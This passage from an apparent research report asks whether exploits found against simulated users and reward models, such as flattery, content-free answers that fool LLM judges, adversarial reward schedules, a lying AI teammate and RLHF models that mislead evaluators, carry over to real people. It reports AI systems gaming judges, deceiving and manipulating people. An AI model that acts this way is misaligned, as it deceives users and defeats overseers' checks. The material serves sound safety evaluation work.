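For flattery, the reward models stayed close to the human rate, and only the language models acting as judges went far above it. The human rate was about 50%, which shows no preference either way, so it is hard to tell whether the judges exaggerated a human tendency or showed one that people don't have.

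A much larger dataset suggests that the simulators exaggerated a real tendency. *The State of HUMAINE*, a report from the research recruitment company Prolific, analyses 49,383 votes by people who talked to two anonymous models and picked a winner. After adjusting for each model's overall quality, an answer that was one standard deviation more flattering than its rival had 1.12 times the odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 53%. Longer answers had slightly lower odds (0.96 times), which fits the finding that people don't reward length for its own sake.

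A reward model trained on the raw HUMAINE votes could learn an exaggerated preference for flattery. Without the adjustment for overall quality, the odds ratio for flattery was 1.33, an effect about two and a half times as large on the logarithmic scale. The difference seems more likely to arise because the models people preferred for other reasons also flattered more. Prolific attributes it to weak models that happen to flatter, but that would make flattery look less popular than it is.

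### What these rates can't settle

The human majority votes in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study are noisy. The study scores agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote, so three raters choosing at random would average 75%. The actual raters averaged 74.1% on flattery and 71.9% on length. For those features, the majority's choice in any one pair was close to arbitrary, and even a perfect model of human taste would often have disagreed with it. This may be why the reward models disagreed with people on about 40.6% of the flattery pairs despite choosing flattery at almost the same rate.

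The overall rates are more reliable. Leaving out ties, people chose the longer answer in 30 of 89 pairs (95% confidence interval about 24% to 44%), well below the models' 60.1%. The vagueness result needs more caution because the researchers, who considered vagueness a flaw, judged those pairs themselves, as the questions required expert knowledge.

The bigger limitation for a developer is that they tested only one strength of flattery. The prompt that added flattery told the model not to go over the top, so the reward models were shown to match people only on mild flattery. The simulated user in the worked example also looks accurate when flattery is mild. To find out whether the reward models' scores would also fall when the praise became excessive, someone would have to test stronger flattery on both the reward models and people.

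The researchers showed that correcting a suspected bias can overshoot. They retrained the reward models on examples where the answer with the suspect feature was always the worse one. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the preference for jargon to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%, and the preference for length to 45.2%. But the models' preference for lists had matched people's before retraining, and training against lists lowered it by 10 points. Because the right amount of a bias isn't always zero, a developer needs the human rate as a target.

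### When the simulator understates the effect

Exaggeration is common but not universal. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares simulated participants with published human findings. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed either no effect or the opposite one. Other simulated effects had the right direction but the wrong size. In one of the paper's tasks, which compared people's own comfort with that of their peers, the typical gap was 1.71 points in people and 0.63 in the simulation. An exploit based on that gap could work nearly three times as well on people as on the simulator. A developer who routinely scaled down simulated effects, assuming they were exaggerated, would make this error worse.

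Simulators may also have particular trouble reproducing the bend in a curve. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced most published main effects but only 46% to 63% of interaction effects, where one factor changes the effect of another. Tiring of praise is similar to an interaction, since the effect of one more compliment depends on how many came before it. Newer models may do better, but a simulator that gets the starting slope right may still get the peak wrong.

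### Supernormal stimuli

A strong response to an absurd input can come from a real tendency rather than an artifact, as experiments on animals show. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on their parent's bill to get food. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a red knitting needle with three white bands than at an accurate model of the parent's head. He also found that small songbirds that lay pale blue, speckled eggs preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off.

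Biologists call such an input a supernormal stimulus. It exaggerates something an animal already responds to and draws a stronger response than anything in nature. No gull's bill looks like a knitting needle, but the chicks responded to it through the same mechanism that gets them fed.

Suppose a simulated chick, built from records of real chicks, pecked wildly at a striped needle. It would be right, since real chicks do the same, but it would be reasonable to suspect covariate shift because the records would contain no needles. Similarly, a chatbot that remembers every detail of a user's life and never gets bored offers a kind of attention that no friend could. If a simulated user responds to it more strongly than anyone has ever responded to a friend, that may be a flaw in the simulator or an accurate prediction.

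To measure the exaggeration, developers have to test how people respond to a stronger stimulus than they ordinarily meet, at least as far as they can safely go. Records of ordinary behaviour aren't enough, because people's responses may look the same within the ordinary range whether they peak soon after it or keep climbing. In one experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot warmer than the typical 2025 model, but that warmth beyond that put them off.

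If developers can't test the strongest version on people, they can check whether the exploit exaggerates a feature that people respond to in its ordinary form. The needle exaggerated the red and contrast of a real bill. Extreme praise exaggerates ordinary praise, so it might be a supernormal stimulus. A line of seventy tildes is also extreme, but a line of seven had no effect on people, so the longer line has no known response to strengthen.

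## Running the exploit against other simulators

Before testing an exploit on people, developers can try it on other simulated users, which costs little and can't hurt anyone. An exploit that depends on one simulator's quirk should fail on simulators without that quirk, while one that depends on a human tendency should work on any simulator that reproduces the tendency. For example, seven tildes probably won't work on a second simulated user, but praise probably will.

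*Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) traces the idea of testing policies on other simulators to Schatzmann and colleagues, who proposed in 2005 comparing simulators by training a policy on each one, testing every policy on every simulator and averaging the results. The paper argues that a policy that does well on all the simulators is more likely to work with real users.

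### Two ways to run the test

In the direct version, developers stop training the policy and run it on the second simulator, once with the exploit and once without.

They can also train a new policy on the second simulator and see whether it learns the same exploit. This helps when the first policy has fitted its exploit to wording that only one simulator responds to. Suppose the praising chatbot always writes "excellent question" and the second simulated user responds only to praise of the user's writing. The exploit would fail in the direct test, but a new policy might learn to praise the writing. A new policy might also never find an exploit that would have worked, so failing to learn the exploit after retraining is weaker evidence than the exploit failing in the direct test.

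### What makes simulators independent enough

For this purpose, two simulators are independent if a flaw in one doesn't make the same flaw more likely in the other. Changing a setting in a simulator doesn't produce an independent one. For example, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents on simulated users who left out some of the information the agents needed, then tested the agents on simulated users who left out more or less. The gains from training mostly carried over, but the paper notes that it didn't test the agents with other simulators or real users.

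Simulators built from the same language model can share its flaws even if their later training differs. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained a model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned five reward models from each version. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data. The researchers then used one reward model to choose the best of a set of replies and scored that reply with the others. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the first gave it higher scores than those from other runs did. A new pretraining run therefore exposed errors that fine-tuning the same model again did not.

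Some exploits, such as formulaic answer formats, worked on all the reward models. The models had all learned from the same human preference data, so their agreement could reflect either the raters' real tastes or a misleading pattern in that data.

Using models from different companies helps only somewhat, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, but accurate models from different companies also shared many errors.

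Some of that agreement may come from wrong options that would tempt people too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting options in a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks. They also measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement on errors was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models that write differently should therefore help, but even the least similar pairs agreed more than chance.

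Shared errors also limit what developers gain by adding simulators. If every pair of simulators has errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging $n$ of them reduces error only as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1.3. Forecasting isn't the same task as rating a chatbot, so developers should measure the correlation on replies that people have already rated. They should include replies like the exploit, because simulators can make unrelated errors on ordinary replies and the same error on strange ones.

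The surest way to make a second simulator independent of the first is to build it differently. A rule-based simulator, for example, has no training data to inherit a flaw from. But two designers who read the same study on polarisation may write the same rule, and their simulators' agreement then adds no evidence beyond the study. A rule-based simulator also can't respond to praise unless somebody wrote a rule for that.

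### Six simulated diners

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, compared tests on simulators with tests on people. They built six simulated customers looking for a restaurant. Three followed hand-written rules, and three used models fitted to human conversations. They trained a booking system on each simulator, ran every system on all six, and had 100 crowd workers try each system and say whether it had solved their problem. In the last column below, a partly solved problem counts as half.

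| Simulator used in training | Success on that simulator | Average success on the other five | Solved for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, template sentences | 97.5% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Rules, sentences retrieved from records | 90.0% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 95.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Fitted, template sentences | 99.0% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Fitted, sentences retrieved from records | 93.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
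| Fitted, generated sentences | 77.0% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

A system's score on its own simulator barely predicted how it would rank with people (rank correlation −0.09). Its average score on the other five simulators predicted this much better (0.83), although six systems are too few to estimate that correlation precisely.

The other simulators exaggerated the failures. The system with the 99% score succeeded with only 23% to 36% of the rule-based customers, yet it scored 78.1% with people. Shi and colleagues found that the rule-based customers had an explicit rule for asking about anything else, while the fitted customers had none, so systems trained on fitted customers got less practice with such requests. This is a gap in training rather than an exploit, and a policy can do badly on a new simulator without having exploited the old one. Developers should therefore test an exploit by comparing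 the same policy with and without it, not just by comparing the policy's scores on two simulators.

Rule-based simulation did better in this study, but it doesn't always. In *ConvLab-3* (2022), a toolkit for building dialogue systems, a policy trained on a rule-based simulator did best only on that simulator, while one trained on a data-driven simulator did best on both data-driven simulators and only slightly worse on the rule-based one.

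### Role-played users, fine-tuned users and 283 people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative recent comparison in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. For three of the four simulated users, they told a language model to play a person with a given goal. The first wrote the whole user side of the conversation, the second began with a real user's opening message, and the third sometimes also took on a persona, such as someone impatient. The fourth was the same language model fine-tuned on what users wrote in about 269,000 real conversations with OpenAI's models. Two other language models scored each conversation, and the average of their scores was the reward.

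The researchers then tested each assistant on the simulators it hadn't trained with. They also fine-tuned a fifth simulator on conversations from a different period and used it only for testing.

The next test used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the next reply. Three language models that were not used in training checked each reply against a list of requirements for that conversation.

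Finally, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and picked the better one. The conversation then continued from that reply for at least five turns. The table compares the untrained assistant with the ones trained on the first role-playing simulator and on the fine-tuned simulator.

| Test | Trained on role-played users | Trained on fine-tuned users |
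|---|---|---|
| First role-playing simulator, gain in score out of 100 | +20.0 | +20.2 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, gain in score | +12.0 | +21.6 |
| Fifth simulator, gain in score | +11.9 | +21.7 |
| WildBench, win rate over the untrained assistant | 55.4% | 68.4% |
| People, win rate over the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 58.1% |

With people, the assistant trained on role-played users did no better than chance against the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained on fine-tuned users clearly beat the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and won 57.3% of its comparisons with the assistant trained on role-played users.

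The earlier tests across simulators had pointed to this result. On the role-playing simulator, the two trained assistants were practically tied. On the fine-tuned simulators, the role-play-trained assistant lost about 40% of its gain, while the other lost none. Suh and colleagues think the role-played users were too predictable and cooperative, so the assistant never learned to deal with vague or awkward follow-ups. The fine-tuned simulator produced these, which made it a better stand-in for people.

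Making the role-played users more realistic helped somewhat. On WildBench, assistants trained with real opening messages beat the untrained assistant 59.9% of the time, and those trained with personas beat it 61.3% of the time. Using a larger language model for the role-playing made no significant difference, while a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%. A larger model playing the same role is therefore a poor choice of second simulator.

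But a developer who relied on the cross-simulator scores would still have been too optimistic. The role-play-trained assistant kept a 12-point gain on simulators it hadn't been trained with, while people saw no improvement. One likely reason is that the researchers seem to have kept the training judges for these tests. An assistant that had learned to score well with those judges would do so whichever simulator played the user. With new judges on WildBench, the assistant's advantage was small. All the simulators also came from the same base model. A fair test would replace the rating model along with the simulated user.

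The human result may also look worse than it would on other tasks. People did only writing tasks, and creative writing was the WildBench category where the role-play-trained assistant trailed the other assistant the most.

The study measured which replies people found more helpful, not whether an assistant had manipulated them, so a reply that someone picked because it flattered them would have counted as a win. The results show that a simulator's realism affects how well helpfulness carries over to people, but they don't show whether a manipulative exploit that works on several simulators would also work on people.

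*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) supports the same conclusion. An agent trained with more varied simulated customers outperformed a standard agent on four unfamiliar simulators, which played sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused customers. It also completed more tasks in 239 chats with 36 people (36.4% against 29.5%). If each agent had half the chats, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −5 to +19 points, so the human result alone is weak evidence.

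### A mistake that many judges share

Simulators can also agree with each other and still be wrong about people. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that mark answers against a reference answer, much as a simulated user's rating model scores replies. They noticed that a policy in training had stopped solving problems and was writing only a few empty words, which its judge kept marking as correct. They then tested other judges on answers with no content.

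Average error rates ranged from almost zero to about 80%. Judges trained specifically to resist such answers accepted almost none. Three leading commercial models of the time, from OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted about 6% to 15%, while several open models from two other companies accepted about 67% to 80%. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. In one family, the error rate was 13% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 67% for the 72-billion-parameter one. Asking the judges to reason first and then taking a majority vote didn't reliably help either.

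No attentive person would accept an empty answer as correct, so this is a simulator artifact. But a developer who found the exploit on one of the large open models and tested it on another from a different company would have seen it work again, and might have concluded that it relied on a human tendency. Vision researchers have a similar problem with images that fool several vision models.

The most likely explanation is that the judges' training had something in common, though Zhao and colleagues don't establish what. They nearly eliminated the error by adding 20,000 examples of content-free answers, marked as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. This suggests that ordinary training data contains too few such answers for judges to learn to reject them. If so, models from different companies could share the flaw because their training data has the same gap.

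*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) audited seven judges and found that some still often accept content-free answers. A purpose-built verifier almost never did, and a model released in 2026 accepted essentially only one kind.

A judge built differently would have exposed the artifact. Even a simple program that checks whether a reply contains an answer would reject an empty reply. Developers therefore learn more from adding one simulator that is built differently than from adding several more language models of the usual kind.

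### What each outcome supports

How much a result should change a developer's mind depends on how likely that result is under each explanation. Suppose developers initially think an exploit is equally likely to depend on a human tendency or on an artifact. The percentages in the next two columns are invented, and the last two columns follow from them by Bayes' rule.

| Second simulator | Chance the exploit works if it depends on a human tendency | Chance it works if it depends on an artifact | Probability of a human tendency after success | Probability after failure |
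|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and sensitive | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Similar training | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Independent but insensitive | 20% | 10% | 67% | 47% |

If the exploit fails on an independent simulator, that is good evidence of an artifact only if the simulator is sensitive to the human tendency in question. On an insensitive simulator, the exploit would probably fail whether or not it was an artifact. Developers can check sensitivity with positive controls, such as forms of praise already known to sway people.

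If the exploit also works on a simulator with similar training, the estimated probability that it reflects a human tendency rises only from 50% to 57%. Success on a simulator built in a different way is much stronger evidence.

Even then, success is weak evidence of how strongly people would respond. If praise adds 60 points on one simulator, 45 on another and 50 on a third, the developers can't conclude that it adds about 50 in people, because all three simulators may exaggerate the effect. In Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas, models from several companies all had a stronger omission bias than people.

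Results often differ by type of simulator. If an exploit works on every role-playing language model but fails on simulators fitted to human records, the language models may share an artifact, or the records may contain too few examples of the exploit for the fitted simulators to learn how people respond. Developers can check how often anything like the exploit appears in the records. An artifact is more likely if it appears often and people didn't respond to it. If it hardly appears, the exploit's failure on the fitted simulators isn't evidence for either explanation.

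## Testing the exploit on people

Different simulators can produce matching results that are all exaggerated, so researchers eventually have to test the exploit on people. They have seldom done this with an exploit that a machine found by attacking a model of people. The most direct test used three simple games.

### An adversary trained on a model of human choice

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted a small neural network to records of people's choices. They trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network towards choices they had picked in advance. Finally, they ran the adversary on new people.

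In the first game, a player chooses between two squares 100 times and sees after each choice whether it earned a one-cent reward. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether to put a reward on the left square, the right square, both or neither. It tries to make the player choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't succeed just by rewarding the target more often.

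But players never see a reward on the square they didn't choose. In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target square until the player settled on it, then assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. With human players, the fitted network tracked each person's choices as they made them, and the adversary used the network's internal state to time the rewards.

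The researchers fitted the network to 484 people from an earlier experiment and tested the adversary on 157 others. The network chose the target 76.4% of the time and people chose it 70% of the time. With 50% as the baseline for both, the transfer ratio is

$$\frac{70-50}{76.4-50}=\frac{20}{26.4}\approx 0.76$$

People's responses shifted in the same direction as the network's but about three quarters as far, so the network mildly exaggerated a human tendency.

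Dezfouli and colleagues also ran the procedure on Q-learning, a standard learning program that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each option gives. They fitted a network to the program's choices, trained an adversary on that network, and then swapped this adversary with the earlier one.

| Adversary trained on | Tested on | Target chosen | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to people | The same network | 76.4% | – |
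| Network fitted to people | New people | 70% | 0.76 |
| Network fitted to people | Network fitted to Q-learning | 55.2% | 0.20 |
| Network fitted to Q-learning | The same network | 73.8% | – |
| Network fitted to Q-learning | The Q-learning program | 73.4% | 0.98 |
| Network fitted to Q-learning | Network fitted to people | 58.1% | 0.34 |

The supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues shows that the last row comes from testing the Q-learning adversary on the network fitted to people, although the paper describes it as applying the adversary to humans. Nobody knows how well it would have worked on people themselves.

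An adversary trained on the wrong kind of learner lost most of its effect. When the network had been fitted to the right learner and that learner was simple, the adversary kept almost all of its effect (0.98). Since the method can work nearly perfectly, the loss of a quarter of the effect with people probably came from something about the people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed.

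Dan and Loewenstein, who devised the game, had already found in simulations that an accurate model of the learner matters (*From choice architecture to choice engineering*, 2019). A fixed schedule of rewards optimised for Q-learning made a Q-learning program choose the target 64% of the time. A schedule optimised for a different model of choice reached only 53%, less than the 55% from a rule of thumb that puts the target's rewards first and the other option's last.

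Researchers then competed to steer people's decisions. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* reports that 3,521 people took part, each playing against one algorithm. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that schedules designed with quantitative models of learning worked best.

### What a ratio of 0.76 leaves open

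The 50% baseline is an assumption based on the squares having equal numbers of rewards. People might favour one square anyway, or respond to the order of rewards even when nobody has optimised it. If an ordinary schedule would have produced 55% in both people and the network, the ratio would be 15/21.4, or 0.70. A control group that played with randomly placed rewards would have measured the baseline in people.

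An average ratio also doesn't show how many people the adversary influenced. Everyone might respond three quarters as strongly as the network, or three quarters of people might respond just as strongly and the rest not at all. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, studied adversarial rewards in a two-option choice task and a response-inhibition task, and classed 36% of participants as resistant. Behaviour before the manipulation partly predicted who was susceptible (correlation −0.60). A policy might be able to make the same prediction and concentrate on the people it can influence.

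Dezfouli and colleagues warn about covariate shift, because they fitted the network to people who played without an adversary. They used networks with at most ten internal units to limit the problem.

They also suggest that experimenters whose participants don't behave as predicted add the new human data to the records, refit the network, train again and repeat. They conjecture that this procedure will often converge. It would suit developers with a harmless exploit, but each round needs new participants and may expose them to a more effective manipulation than the last.

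### Mistakes and misplaced trust

The second game tests self-control. Players press the space bar when they see a common signal and hold back when they see a rare one, which appears in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare signals and received no information about how the player was doing. It put more of them towards the end, where people in the earlier data had made more mistakes. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random.

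That is 23% more errors from timing alone. But the analysis included only people who made fewer than 32 errors, presumably to remove players who weren't paying attention. This cut-off would also remove anyone who made 32 or more errors because of the adversary, so the figures may understate its effect.

In the third game, a person receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can give any amount of it to a trustee. The experimenters triple that amount, and the trustee decides how much to give back. The researchers fitted a network to data from 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random, then trained two adversaries to play the trustee.

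One adversary maximised its own earnings. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. With 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee. The other adversary aimed to equalise the two players' earnings, and with 155 people it left a smaller gap than either the random trustee or the first adversary. Both did slightly worse with people than with the network. Transfer to people evidently doesn't depend on whether the influence is harmful, so developers have to judge harm separately.

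### A teammate that lies

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested a planned attack on 25 teams of three students. The teams answered 25 trivia questions with an AI teammate. After a discussion in each round, every student divided "influence points" among the three students and the AI, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right.

The AI answered 75% of questions correctly in the first ten rounds. In each of the other 15, it chose whether to lie. When it lied, it backed the student with the best record so far, provided that student was wrong this time. It would lose the team's trust if it lied too often, so it needed a model of how trust changes.

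For 12 teams, it used a hand-built model from psychology. In the model's basic form, average trust in a teammate is

$$\frac{1+w_s n_s}{2+w_s n_s+w_f n_f}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers so far, and $w_s$ and $w_f$ set how much each kind counts. If both weights are 1, a teammate with seven right answers and three wrong ones has a trust of 8/12, or 0.67. The order of the answers makes no difference in this model. For the other 13 teams, the AI used a small neural network fitted to human data, which took into account how everyone had done in the last five rounds.

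The attack planned with the neural network lowered scores compared with the first ten rounds (p < 0.01), and lowered them more than the attack planned with the hand-built model did (p < 0.05). Scores also fell under the hand-built model's attack, but not significantly (p = 0.12).

Members of a team influence one another, so the sample size is 25 teams, not 75 students. Comparing 12 teams with 13 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. A study this small will usually miss moderate effects and tend to overestimate any it finds. The results are decent evidence that the neural network's attack harmed teams like these, but poor evidence of how much. They don't show that the hand-built model's attack was harmless.

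The cause of the difference between the attacks is also unclear. The attacker with the hand-built model maximised the predicted gap between the team's scores without and with the AI, and planned the whole game. The other attacker minimised the team's predicted score and looked five rounds ahead. The better model of people may have caused the difference, but the different objective may have too.

The baseline has problems too. Every team faced the attack after round ten, so tiredness could explain part of the drop in scores. An AI that answers wrongly more often also lowers the team's score, even if it picks the rounds at random, because any points assigned to it in those rounds are wasted. A control group with an AI that gave as many wrong answers at random would have shown how much the planning added to the drop.

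### Wrong answers that people accept

The researchers in those experiments set out to build an attacker. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead trained language models to give correct answers, then checked whether the models had become better at misleading people (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model or another automatic score usually replaces human raters.

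One task was to answer questions about a long story and argue for the answer, and the other was to write computer programs. Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but people accepted more of the wrong ones.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model fitted to judgments of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
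| Stories, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The human evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgments. The rates in the table cover only questions that both models got wrong, so the increase can't be due to the two models getting different questions wrong.

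Such an exploit might transfer to people if the simulated evaluator shares their weaknesses. In the programming task, both relied on a few simple tests. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). After training, faulty programs often passed the evaluators' own tests, which the model had never seen.

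The programming task had only ten evaluators, all students, compared with 35 for the story task. Error rates rose for nine of the ten, and the average increase was barely significant (p = 0.049). Their judgments on 250 problems measure these ten students well but are much weaker evidence about other programmers.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training. The reward models for the story task were never given the story. The model being trained was given a version cut so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to give answers that sounded correct.

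When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the exploit disappeared. They attribute the exploit to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy fell back to near chance and the exploit didn't return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation.

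In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team says that cutting texts short is common and that they withheld the story to imitate evaluators without time to check a long document. This setup may be realistic for some companies, but it makes the result weaker evidence about training in general.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and their criticism mostly concerns how the exploit arose. People in that study did accept more wrong answers, whatever led the model to produce them. A reward model that isn't shown the story can't check a quotation from it, and a person with three minutes and a story of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) often can't either. A bug in the simulator can therefore lead a policy to an exploit that works on people, so developers who find a bug shouldn't assume the exploit is harmless.

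### When people don't respond like the simulation

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran nearly the same experiment on simulated users and on people. A language model summarised articles, and the user edited each summary to suit an audience such as young children. They tested whether the summaries needed less editing once the model had learned from earlier edits. In one version the model saw the last few edits, and in another it kept a running list of the user's preferences.

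With GPT-4o as the user, both versions improved after a single edit and then stopped improving. With people, the version that saw earlier edits showed no significant improvement. The version with the running list did improve significantly, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because the participants seemed tired and had mostly just deleted sentences. They conclude that learning from edits did not benefit people, which contradicts the simulation.

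The simulated users' edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, so their preferences were easier to learn. Their summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people. Testing with simulated users plausibly made the system look more helpful than it is.

But the evidence that people got no benefit is weak. Of 76 people recruited, 64 finished. The researchers excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged, leaving 30 in three groups of 8 to 13. For the 13 whose model saw earlier edits, the published test implies a 95% confidence interval from about half a standard deviation worse to three quarters better. That range includes improvements large enough to be useful.

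The exclusions matter too, because someone who leaves a summary unchanged may be careless, but plenty of real users also accept whatever they are given. Gröner and Chiou report that looser exclusions didn't significantly change their conclusions. They also lost more people from the running-list groups, perhaps because those participants had to wait longer for each summary. When one version of a system loses more people than another, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, even if the researchers assigned everyone at random.

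### Choosing the people and the baseline

The participants should resemble the people who will use the system, and none of them should have supplied data for the simulator. Crowd workers are convenient and may be fine for testing tildes, but they could differ from a therapy chatbot's users in ways that affect the results. Developers can recruit extra people from groups they worry about and report those groups' results separately, as long as the test is safe for them.

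Participants should usually talk to the policy rather than read transcripts. The adversary in the choice game timed its rewards to each player's most recent choices, so a recording of its game with someone else would have lost most of that adaptation. Reading is enough if the exploit is the same for everyone, like a line of tildes.

The baseline should be what people would otherwise get, which is rarely nothing. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two manipulative AI agents with a neutral one in a trial with 233 people. In financial decisions, 62.3% of people who talked to the basic manipulative agent shifted towards a harmful option, but so did 35.8% of those who talked to the neutral one, so the manipulation accounts for 26.5 percentage points. In emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The difference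 there was larger, at 29.5 points, although a smaller share of people shifted with either agent.

Sometimes there are several reasonable baselines. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI's predictions with either a manipulated explanation or one generated by either of two standard methods, which allows a comparison with the explanations people would ordinarily see. To calculate a transfer ratio, developers also have to run the simulator against the same baseline.

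### Enough people to show that an effect is absent

A study that can detect an effect may still measure it imprecisely. Suppose the praising chatbot's developers test 250 people per group, which is usually enough to detect the 12-point effect of praise, and observe exactly 12 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 4 to 20 points. Dividing by the simulator's 60 points gives a transfer ratio between 0.06 and 0.34. The developers would know that praise works on people, but not whether the simulator exaggerates the effect threefold or sixteenfold. Halving the interval takes four times as many people.

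Showing that an effect is absent takes more people still. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, so the developers first choose a margin, the smallest effect that would change their decision. They then run an equivalence test, which succeeds if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. (It is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

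Suppose tildes have no effect on people and 30% of replies get top ratings. For an 80% chance of passing the test with margin $\delta$, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{2\times 0.3\times 0.7\times 8.57}{\delta^2}$$

people, each rating one reply. That comes to 360 for a margin of 10 points, 1,440 for 5 points and 9,000 for 2 points. If the developers only need to rule out an increase, about 1,040 per group are enough for the 5-point margin.

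If the tildes appear to raise the share of top ratings by one percentage point, the 90% interval runs from about −2 to +4 points with 1,440 people per group, and from about −10 to +12 with 100 per group. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the larger study lets the developers conclude that any effect is small, under 5 points in either direction.

The developers should set the margin before they see the data, so they aren't tempted to pick one that the results happen to satisfy. They should also include a positive control. If participants ignore that too, they may have just been clicking through, and the study can't show that the exploit has no effect.

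An equivalence test concerns the average effect, so it can't rule out a strong effect on a few people. If one person in a thousand might come to serious harm, the developers should work out how many participants they need to include even one such person, as they would for any rare response.

### Replacing a harmful test

Some exploits are too dangerous to test on people. For example, nobody should let a chatbot encourage participants to stop taking their medication to find out how many would. Developers can run safer tests instead, but each leaves part of the question unanswered.

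One option is to test a milder version of the exploit. A chatbot could give a participant one compliment instead of twenty, or leave out a minor drawback of a product instead of a danger. This shows whether people respond and in which direction, but not what happens at full strength, where the response may level off, reverse or suddenly get worse. Testing several mild strengths lets the developers see whether the response is already flattening.

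Another option is to keep the exploit at full strength and lower the stakes. Participants could book an imaginary trip with the chatbot that lies about failed bookings, and learn the truth a few minutes later. Dezfouli and colleagues paid players 40 cents plus a cent per reward, so the adversary could cost each player only a few cents. But people may behave differently when the stakes are higher. Someone with savings at risk might check the chatbot's advice more carefully, or might be desperate enough to believe it. Low-stakes results could overstate or understate how well the exploit works, and developers can't tell which from the results alone.

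Participants who know exactly what the trick is may no longer fall for it, which makes informed consent difficult. An ethics board approved the trivia game study even though the students didn't know that their AI teammate would turn against them. Researchers can ask people to agree to a study whose full purpose they will learn afterwards, then debrief them by explaining what was false, correcting any mistaken beliefs and offering to delete their data.

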